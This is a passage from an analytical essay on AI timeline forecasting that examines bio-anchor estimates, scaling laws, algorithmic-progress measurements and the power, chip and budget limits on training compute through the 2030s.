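Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), identifies algorithmic progress as the decisive error. Cotra assumed progress of about 30 percent a year, but the measured rate is 200 percent. Alexander explains that matching the image classifier behind her estimate was already easy by then, and that methods improve faster on hard tasks, which leave more room for improvement. Her adjustment made the error worse. Without it, she would have assumed that the compute needed halves every 16 months, which would have closed about a third of the gap.

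He considers Cotra's spending forecast pretty close. That is fair up to 2025, since she expected spending to double every six months until then. But she expected a sharp slowdown afterwards, and training compute was still growing fivefold a year in 2026. This second error has little effect on her median. In the simplified model, spending reaches its cap around 2042, and the medium-horizon requirement becomes affordable in 2046. If spending instead grows 3.5-fold a year, it reaches the cap around 2029, but the date when the requirement becomes affordable does not change.

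By contrast, if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year from 2020, the same requirement becomes affordable in 2032. This supports Alexander's claim that correcting one input would nearly have fixed the forecast, but only if Cotra's limit on algorithmic gains is also removed. With the ten-thousandfold limit she allowed for long horizons, the gains end in 2028 and the requirement becomes affordable only in 2039. Few readers discussed this limit, which delays the date by about seven years.

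Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. The 3.6 looks like a mistake, because Cotra's three growth rates multiply to about 2.4, and 3.6 is the figure Alexander gives for measured growth in physical compute alone. The forecast was therefore further off than he reports.

He also thinks the short-horizon anchor has been ruled out, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours and are not yet transformative. But Cotra's horizon measures how much experience a model needs for each learning signal during training, while the newer measurements track the length of the tasks it can complete after training. If anything, a model that learned mostly by predicting the next word and can now work for hours is evidence that short-horizon training can produce the ability to do long tasks.

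The retrospective relies on John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model, which brings full automation of the economy forward from about 2040 to about 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, also reports this shift. Faster growth in compute and methods alone moves the date to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from cutting the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Crox derived the lower figure from a guess that the AI systems of 2024 could do 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. The growth rates are measured, but nobody has yet tested either training requirement.

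Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, had pointed out another problem in 2022. Cotra's model used a probability distribution for the compute requirement but single values for the price trend and algorithmic progress, so its forecast understated her uncertainty. That helps explain why it gave dates as early as 2030 a less than 10 percent chance, even though she had described both trends as guesses.

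## What each level of computing power brought in practice

Moravec, Cotra and Davidson all assumed that more compute brings more capability. People in several fields have recorded both for decades, so researchers can check how much capability improves with a tenfold increase in compute. The relation is regular in chess, weather forecasting and the training of language models. Compute predicts much less reliably when a particular skill will appear, which is what forecasters most want to know.

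### Steady gains from exponential growth

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared performance with computing power in five fields. In each they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute, so the slope gives the gain from a tenfold increase:

| Field | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation explained by compute | Data points |
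|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error smaller by 0.30 to 0.36 °F | 73% to 94% | 18 to 22 per forecast length |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil drilling (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

Each tenfold increase in compute raises performance by a fixed step. In chess, a program that considers ten moves at each turn must examine 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead and a million to look six ahead. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving each box's length, width and height takes eight times as much calculation. The US weather service increased its computing power almost a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. Its average error in forecasting temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017.

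These returns look meagre partly because the Elo scale is logarithmic. Each 400 points multiplies a program's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a gain of 242 points multiplies them by four. Measured in odds, chess programs also improved exponentially, though more slowly than their hardware.

Saying that compute "explained" a share of the improvement is also a weaker claim than saying that compute caused it. Compute rose over the same decades in which programmers learned to write better programs, so some of the gains attributed to compute may have come from better programming. Thompson and colleagues partly accept this, because they count the changes in algorithms needed to use a bigger machine as part of its effect. They defend the causal interpretation with engineering tests. The weather service, for example, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether a machine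 twice as fast would improve the forecast. The Deep Blue team expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed when it planned the hardware to beat Kasparov. These are good reasons to believe that compute helps, but they don't establish the percentages.

The figures for proteins and oil are much less reliable. Only five protein-folding models had usable compute data, out of about 200 papers. For oil, the study dropped ExxonMobil, Total and Chevron because their data were too sparse or implausible. It also estimated that BP's drilling success rate at a fixed level of computing fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easy sites ran out. BP's computing power grew about 70 percent a year, which would raise the success rate by only 10 points a year at the fitted rate. Taken literally, these estimates mean that BP's success rate fell by 4 points every year for two decades. Compute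 grew so steadily over time that the regression can hardly separate the effect of compute from the effect of time.

Even where the trend lines fit well, they give only rough dates. The typical chess program lies 180 Elo points off the line, which corresponds to a 5.6-fold difference in compute, or about five years of growth at the rate chess programs increased theirs. The typical error in Go also corresponds to between five and six years. Unaided judgement can be further off. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut guessed that computers might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, nineteen years later. This comparison favours the fitted line, because Thompson and colleagues had all the data when they fitted it, while a forecaster in 1997 would have had to guess the slope.

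### Sutton's lesson and the reply to it

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) turned this history into advice for researchers. Rich Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. He argued that general methods that can exploit more computation clearly win in the end. Hardware changes little during a typical project, so a researcher can get ahead by building in human knowledge of the problem. Over a longer period, computation becomes so much cheaper that methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, overtake the handcrafted ones. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

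This argument is close to Moravec's thesis, but it concerns which methods will succeed rather than when. It gives no compute requirement, so it can't be used to derive a date. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, also asks how far it extends, since the past successes all came on problems suited to search or learning.

The main objection to the view that scale beat human knowledge is that this knowledge became part of the systems that scaled. You On AI Field Guide's *The Bitter Lesson* attributes this objection to historians of the field. In computer vision, for example, the 1989 digit-reading network that Andrej Karpathy rebuilt in 2022 was a convolutional network, which has a built-in assumption that a stroke means the same thing wherever it appears in the image. When Karpathy replaced it with a small transformer, a more general design, of about the same size and using about as much arithmetic,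 the results were worse.

Sutton could answer that this is the temporary advantage he described, on a problem small enough for built-in knowledge to help. Both sides can be right, because the objection is about how to assign credit for past progress and doesn't contradict the prediction that methods which can absorb more compute will eventually win. In Go, a new search method arrived in 2006 and greatly improved the programs. Two years later, its users moved it to supercomputers because it could use the extra compute.

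### What a scaling law predicts

The most precise link between compute and performance comes from language models. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, and its loss measures how badly it does on average. The usual scaling law for this loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022, is

*loss = E + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens in the training text, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. *E* is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text exactly. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so at a fixed compute budget a bigger model means less text. At the best split the two fractions shrink in step, and the part of the loss above *E* falls in proportion to

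*compute^(−ab ÷ (a + b))*

The exponent is small and varies between studies. Hoffmann's experiments give 0.154, which means that ten times the compute removes 30 percent of the avoidable loss and 90 times the compute halves it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured 0.093 with different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens. At that rate, halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times the compute.

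Researchers at first misjudged how best to split computing power between more parameters and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that parameters should grow much faster than training text, and developers then trained several large models on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow at the same rate.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, explain why scaling laws are easy to miss in small models. Every training run needs settings such as the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the model. When they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, they saw no law, but with 256 they found an accurate one in models of only 4 to 34 million parameters. A scaling law therefore describes the best performance possible with a given amount of compute, and a developer who chooses the settings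 badly will get less.

### From loss to benchmark scores

Researchers can tell little from a model's loss about whether it can solve an algebra problem. To predict that, they have to relate compute to scores on particular tests.

Under controlled conditions this works well. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, at Apple, trained a large family of models with the same recipe and fitted the formula

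*−ln(accuracy) = A ÷ compute^α*

separately for each benchmark, after subtracting what a model would score by guessing. The formula gives an S-shaped curve. If one tenfold increase in compute takes a model from 50 to 65 percent, the next three take it to about 77, 85 and 90 percent. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curves to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and then predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2 percentage points. The worst, on school mathematics problems, was 5.6 points.

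For a forecaster, the limits of these predictions matter more than their errors. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so a factor of 6.7 covers about 14 months of growth. OpenAI predicted further ahead with GPT-4, estimating its average result on a set of programming problems from models that had used a thousandth of the compute, a gap equivalent to a little over four years of growth. But both groups predicted their own models, using training recipes they knew. Krajewski and colleagues also used only runs that already scored at least five points above guessing, so their method can't predict when a skill will first appear, only how it will improve afterwards.

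On other collections of tests, performance improves much less predictably. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others, performance jumped suddenly, got worse with scale, rose and then fell, or showed no clear pattern. Small differences between studies also changed the result. On one test of common sense, performance improved smoothly in one study but went up and down in another that offered a different number of answer choices.

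The 46 tasks came from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), whose title seems to suggest the opposite. That study predicted the average error over many tasks and left individual tasks to future work. Averages are easier to predict because irregularities in single tasks partly cancel out. A forecast of "general capability" may therefore be more reliable than a forecast of any particular skill, though people usually care more about particular skills.

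Better statistical methods can make predictions more accurate. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a neural network that learned from the training histories of public models and predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. However, the network uses a model's results so far, so it can only make predictions once training has begun. Compute alone is much less reliable for predicting performance across developers. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models trained with similar compute differ substantially in reasoning and in following instructions, partly because developers train them further in different ways.

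### Compute or better methods?

Forecasts of effective compute treat physical compute and better methods as independent, but research since 2024 suggests that the two are hard to separate.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It related scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, to each model's training compute, release period and developer. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. Improvements shared by all developers raised performance as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would have, while the compute of the best models grew about 5,000-fold. The study therefore attributes 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to compute.

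The factor of 5,000 looks too high. The best early model in the study is Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, using about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Multiplying that by 5,000 gives 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, the best late model. That is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, which came out after GPT-4.5. Perhaps the starting point was an even earlier, smaller model. The conclusion still holds, because even a factor of 600, which would put GPT-4.5 level with Grok 4, is far larger than 7.5.

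Away from the frontier, methods matter much more. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32 percent of the differences. Even after allowing for developer and release period, the models at the 90th percentile used their compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Among the main developers, the compute needed for a fairly low score fell 50-fold. Some of that saving may be an accounting effect, because a small model can learn from the output of a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an early example that kept 97 percent of the large model's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the large model.

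Gundlach and colleagues studied where the efficiency gains come from. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, had estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed modern components from a small transformer, one at a time and then together, and compared it with an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced. Together, the changes raised efficiency 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. The total stayed below 100-fold even after the team included published estimates for better data and other changes they couldn't test.

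Their explanation is that some gains grow with compute. Suppose that the avoidable loss falls as *compute^(−a)* with an old method and as *compute^(−b)* with a new one, where *b* is larger than *a*. To match the new method, the old one needs more compute by a factor proportional to

*compute^(b ÷ a − 1)*

which keeps rising as the runs get bigger. In the experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a modest loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one. Extrapolated to a typical large model of 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, all the gains together come to 3,360-fold. The move to transformers and Hoffmann's correction of the split between parameters and text account for 88 percent of this on a logarithmic scale.

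Models can seem to become more efficient each year even when their design hasn't changed, depending on what they are compared with. Models of one modern design seem to gain 63 percent in efficiency a year relative to an LSTM, simply because developers keep making them larger and training them with more compute. The same models are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so that comparison shows no progress.

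The extrapolation is bold because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude short of the target. Gundlach and colleagues admit that better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Epoch AI also criticises the length of the extrapolation.

 

Better training data explain part of the rest. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han combined model designs from successive years with public text collections from those years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and switching from GPT-2's design to a 2025 design helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Making both changes helped as much as about a 15-fold increase over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, well below the 44-fold obtained by multiplying the two separate gains.

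Published rates of progress differ widely:

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolated to the compute of 2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared improvements on one exam | about 3.4-fold |
| Patel and Han | Designs and data at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.6-fold |
| Epoch AI | All training, including the stages after pretraining | about 10-fold (2 to 50) |

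The last row is an informal best guess, and its range is the most useful part. For forecasting, how much progress depends on scale may matter more than its exact rate. Assuming threefold progress a year brought Cotra's medium-horizon date forward to 2032. If much of that progress appears only because training runs keep growing, it will slow when they stop, and a forecast that extends the trends in progress and training-run size separately will give too early a date.

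### Modern methods on old machines

Running a modern program on an old computer shows what the machine could have done with better software. Thompson and colleagues cite a test that found a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 personal computer. Such computers ran at roughly 100 MIPS at most, while Moravec had estimated that matching Deep Blue required 3 million MIPS. Better methods therefore made up for about a 30,000-fold difference in computing power, equivalent to nearly 1,100 Elo points at the fitted rate.

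That is hard to reconcile with the claim that ideas contributed only 12 percent of the progress in chess. Moravec's figure was what the methods of 1997 required, and a forecaster who treated it as a minimum would have been wrong by more than four orders of magnitude. The test doesn't show that anyone could have written the program in 1994, because its programmers developed and tested it on much faster machines.

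Karpathy's experiment with the 1989 digit reader allows a closer look at the ingredients. The original network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a workstation, and his version took about 90 seconds on a laptop. The original images are lost, so he substituted similar ones. He then added newer techniques step by step and counted the mistakes on 2,007 test images:

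| Version | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 82 |
| Newer way of scoring errors during training | 87 |
| Newer method of adjusting the parameters | 72 |
| Slightly shifted copies of the images, 60 passes instead of 23 | 43 |
| Random switching-off of units and a simpler unit, 80 passes | 32 |
| All of these, with seven times as many images | 24 |

The biggest improvement came from training for longer and shifting the images by up to a pixel, which in effect creates more data. So part of the gain credited to "modern methods" came from more data and compute. Simply giving the 1989 network seven times as many images cut its mistakes to 54.

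With the improved methods, a training run would have taken almost twelve days on the 1989 workstation. That was practical, so ideas and data limited the result on this small problem, not the compute needed to run the better version. Compute did limit the search for ideas, because a researcher with one workstation could have tried only about thirty such runs a year. It also limited any attempt at something larger. Karpathy ran out of easy improvements and thought that further gains would need a larger network, and so a bigger computer.

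Patel and Han's experiment allows a similar test for GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019. With newer designs and training text, developers in 2025 needed about a fifteenth of the compute to reach the same benchmark scores. Price-performance growth of 37 to 49 percent a year also made each operation 7 to 11 times cheaper over those six years. Together, these gains imply that training a model as good as GPT-2 should have cost about 1 percent as much in 2025 as in 2019. But the experiment's runs were much smaller than GPT-2's own training, and the savings may be different at that size. Training GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters on one pass over 9 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, eight times the largest run in the experiment.

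Most of the gain came from more carefully collected and filtered text, which suggests that developers in 2019 lacked good data more than good designs. Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on designs was unimportant. Many newer designs mainly keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that small experiments can't show.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores substantially higher on a broad exam. From this comparison, Epoch AI derives progress of two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI had enough compute in 2020 to train a much better model than GPT-3, but it lacked the methods and data, and perhaps the larger models from which a small one can learn.

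### Moravec's requirement and the systems of 2026

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power implies that 30 years of learning takes 10²³ operations. GPT-3's training in 2020 used three times that many, GPT-4's about 200 times and Grok 4's about 5,000 times. If the computation a brain does in a human lifetime were enough to train a human-level mind with available methods, developers would have had one by about 2020. Cotra's decision to set her lifetime anchor far above the brain's own total looks sensible in hindsight.

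Running a model like GPT-3 takes about two operations per parameter, or 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations, for each token. At five tokens a second, roughly the pace of speech, that is under 2 × 10¹² operations per second, about a fiftieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. GPT-3 therefore needed more computation to learn to write fluent text than his estimate implies, but much less to produce it. Neither comparison refutes his estimate for the whole brain, since GPT-3 could do only a small part of what a brain does.

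Progress since then has been fast. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) starts with BERT, a Google language model from October 2018 that could classify text but not write a coherent paragraph. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had earned full marks on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems without using tools. Anthropic graded the answers under its own procedure after the contest. By then, the leading systems also used software tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

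Training compute alone doesn't account for all of this. Developers have also taught models to reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, though it also made them more expensive to run. A forecast based on training compute would have missed that gain.

The order in which Moravec expected his flood of computing power to cover human abilities has held up only in part:

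| Ability | Moravec's expectation in 1998 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | The water was already reaching it | By 2021 the best program's rating was 665 points above the highest human rating |
| Theorem proving | The water was already reaching it | Full marks on Olympiad problems in 2026, by Anthropic's grading |
| Social interaction | Among the last, by about 2048 | Fluent written conversation came more than twenty years early |
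| Hand-eye coordination | Among the last, by about 2048 | No robot has yet shown an ordinary person's range of manual skill |

Conversation is a large part of social interaction, and he placed it much too late. It probably came early because models could easily be trained on the enormous amount of language people had already written down, while nobody has a comparable record of what hands feel and do. Models have generally become good at the tasks developers could train them on, which is also why their abilities are so uneven. For example, some did well on the US bar exam when they were nowhere near able to practise law.

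Physical skill seems to be coming last, as Moravec expected. He thought that seeing and moving need the most computation because evolution has refined them for so long, in which case robots should improve as their computers do. Another possible explanation is that robots have too little recorded experience to learn from. Faster chips would then help mainly by making it easier to simulate that experience or to learn from less of it.

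## How far the growth can continue after 2026

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and forecasts for the 2030s depend heavily on how long that can last. Until about 2030, the limits are mostly practical, such as how fast companies can build power plants and chip factories. Later, spending can't keep rising so fast, and growth will depend more on how much chips can improve.

### Four limits on the way to 2030

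In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year, its estimate of the trend, until 2030. The largest run would then use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI left aside whether anyone would pay for it and estimated the largest run that each of four physical limits would allow:

| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
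| Power, one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, data centres across the US | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Delays like those of present hardware | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

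The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needs up to 1,700 watts, including cooling and networking, so the cluster needs up to 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit training to halve energy use again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or 6 GW. All US data centres drew about 20 GW in 2024.

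Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, 30 times the largest training set known at the time. By Hoffmann's rule, a model trained on 30 times the text should also have 30 times the parameters, which requires 900 times the compute, or up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is less than half of what the trend requires for 2030. The higher estimates of available data rely on pictures, video and sound.

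Latency limits the size of a training run because each step has to wait for the one before. If data centres all over the US worked on the same model, signals would need about 110 milliseconds to travel back and forth for each step, so a 300-day run would have time for 240 million steps. At 60 million tokens per step, a figure that GPT-4's developers may have reached, the run could still use up to 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

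Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was probably feasible and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chips. Its estimates of the training compute that power across the US could support span a factor of 100, but that is only 3.3 years of growth if compute quadruples each year.

### The same limits in late 2026

By mid-2025 developers were slightly ahead of that schedule. Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is the largest that Epoch AI lists, and fourfold annual growth from July 2025 would cover the remaining factor of 400 by late 2029. Developers now rarely publish how much computing power they use for training, but the hardware for bigger runs exists. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and uses about 1.1 GW. In 100 days at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, it could do 2.4 × 10²⁷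 FLOP, about five times as much as Grok 4's training used.

Power looks less restrictive than it did in 2024. Epoch AI expected then that AI data centres in the US would have about 30 GW by 2030, and that a single training run might get 26 percent of it, or 8 GW. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, the International Energy Agency now expects companies to add 120 GW of data centres worldwide by then, three quarters of it for AI. Epoch AI estimates that the US has received 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022. If it keeps that share, it would get about 65 GW of the new AI capacity, and a training run that got 26 percent of that would have 17 GW.

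The grid may not keep up with these plans. New transmission lines in the US take about ten years to build, and in 2024 new power plants waited an average of five years for a connection. Some companies have installed jet engines on their sites to generate electricity, but turbine blades are now scarce too. Money is a smaller obstacle. Epoch AI calculated that paying for power, including new gas plants, would add about 20 percent to the cost of the chips in 2024 and 40 percent in 2030. Politics could also slow construction. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) notes that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, in an election where many candidates campaigned against data centres.

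Epoch AI had identified two bottlenecks in chip production: high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity by 60 percent a year through 2026. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This is consistent with TSMC's plan if computing power per packaged wafer also grew about 1.6-fold a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, which matches the highest forecast for Nvidia's H100 sales in all of 2024.

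Memory has become very expensive. By May 2026 it made up nearly two thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Manufacturers had expanded production of high-bandwidth memory largely by diverting capacity from ordinary memory, which raised the price of ordinary memory. Alderson's *Is the AI compute crunch here* reports that one common type rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025.

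Lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, may be the next constraint. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the kind that the most advanced chips require. In 2024 Nvidia's H100s used only about 5 percent of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity, so Nvidia could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers. If AI chips need 60 percent more wafers each year, they will fill that capacity by about 2030, and any further growth will require new factories and machines. TSMC's wafer capacity grew only 8 percent a year from 2014 to 2023, but the company is now investing more. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* puts its planned spending for 2026 at up to $56 billion.

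Investors have so far supplied the capital that the 2024 study assumed would be available. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year before. Over the first nine months, their capital expenditure came to 2.3 percent of US GDP, compared with 1.33 percent in 2025. All except Microsoft now spend more on it than their operations bring in. Understanding AI considers a bubble less likely than it did a year ago, because AI revenue has more than kept pace with investment. But companies that depend on outside capital can grow only as long as lenders and shareholders are willing to fund them.

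### Growth depends on what the chips are doing

How soon the world's AI chips become a thousand times more powerful depends on the measure. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and at that rate a thousandfold increase would take four and a half years. Peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold a year, so the same increase would take more than seven years.

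The difference comes largely from memory. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read the model's parameters and the stored text of every user. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. One read of the parameters takes 0.87 milliseconds and serves all users. Each user with 8,500 tokens of text adds about 265 megabytes to read, and an agent with 128,000 tokens adds fifteen times as much. The Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could therefore write about 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for long ones.

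Li's index assumes an even longer text of 262,000 stored tokens. By that standard, one of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips does the work of eight previous-generation H200s. The index measures theoretical capacity. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that a GB300 reached about half of that capacity in a test with the model Kimi K3. The article also forecasts slower growth, because Nvidia's next generation should bring only a 2.2-fold gain per chip for this kind of work.

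Peak speed used to be the natural measure of a chip for training, because training processes many tokens at once. But developers now also train models by letting them attempt long tasks and rewarding success. This uses chips in much the same way as running agents. Forecasts of training compute based on peak speed may therefore understate what new chips contribute.

### If budgets stop growing

The power needs and hardware costs of the leading AI supercomputers have doubled every year. Epoch AI calculates that if this continues, the largest in 2030 will need 9 GW and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Seven more doublings would bring the power need to 1,150 GW in 2037, nearly the combined capacity of all US power plants in 2024, and a cost of $200 billion in 2030 would grow to about $26 trillion. Budgets will have to grow more slowly well before then, even if AI is very profitable.

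Longer training runs have also contributed to past growth, but they can't contribute much more once runs last close to a year. If the compute used in the largest run then kept growing fivefold a year while the peak compute of all the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold, the run's share of those chips would nearly double each year. A run that started with 1 percent of the chips would need nearly all of them after seven years.

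The wait for a thousandfold increase in training compute depends on which parts of the growth continue:

| What continues | Growth per year | Years for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of language-model training as measured since 2020 | 5-fold | 4.3 |
| More chips, longer runs and faster chips, estimated separately | 3.55-fold | 5.5 |
| More chips and faster chips | 2.4-fold | 7.9 |
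| More computing power per dollar | 1.4-fold | 20.5 |

Developers would need a thousandfold increase to go from 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which looks feasible for 2030, to the 2 × 10³² FLOP that Crox assumed for full automation. If compute grew 3.55-fold a year, they would reach that level in 2036. If budgets froze at the end of 2030, they would reach it in about 2051, not counting better methods.

If better methods keep adding a threefold gain a year, effective compute will grow 15-fold a year on the present trend, and 4.2-fold a year even if budgets are frozen. With frozen budgets, a thousandfold gain would take 4.8 years instead of 2.6, which is a much milder slowdown. But researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which also need compute.

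### From slower compute to slower progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds that dependence into a forecast of the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of software task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

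They assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, *A × C*, where *C* is training compute and *A* is the gain from better methods. They also assume that methods improve at a rate that depends on *E*, the compute used for experiments:

*dA/dt = constant × A^(1 − β) × E^λ*

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of methods, which is proportional to *E^λ ÷ A^β*. That rate is steady only when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so

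*growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E*

If training and experiments each take a fixed share of total compute, they grow at the same rate *g* as the total. Then

*growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g*

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. In principle γ could change as models get bigger. But time horizon and compute have both grown at steady rates, which requires γ to be constant. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon therefore halves too.

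γ is estimated at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with the same methods makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. With λ ÷ β at about 0.95, a figure from related work, ten times the total compute eventually makes the horizon 7.7 times as long, because the extra experiments also improve the methods.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in one family share methods and differ mainly in compute. A single value of γ for both families accounted for 91 percent of the variation within them, or 95 percent after a correction for how each model's compute was split between parameters and text. The largest models did slightly worse than a constant γ predicts. Most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

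Methods don't vary within a family, so this test can't show whether better methods depend on compute, which is the assumption that matters most for a slowdown. If they do, halving compute's growth rate from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year would slow the time horizon's growth by 50 percent. If methods improved threefold a year regardless of compute, it would slow by 30 percent.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information, and assumed that growth would then continue at the final year's rate. In this projection, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly afterwards. AI systems would then complete one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, they would reach one-month tasks seven years later than the old trend implies.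 The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens in the slow period. If γ falls as models grow, the delays get longer, and one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability come seven years late instead of two.

### Progress has sped up without a matching rise in compute

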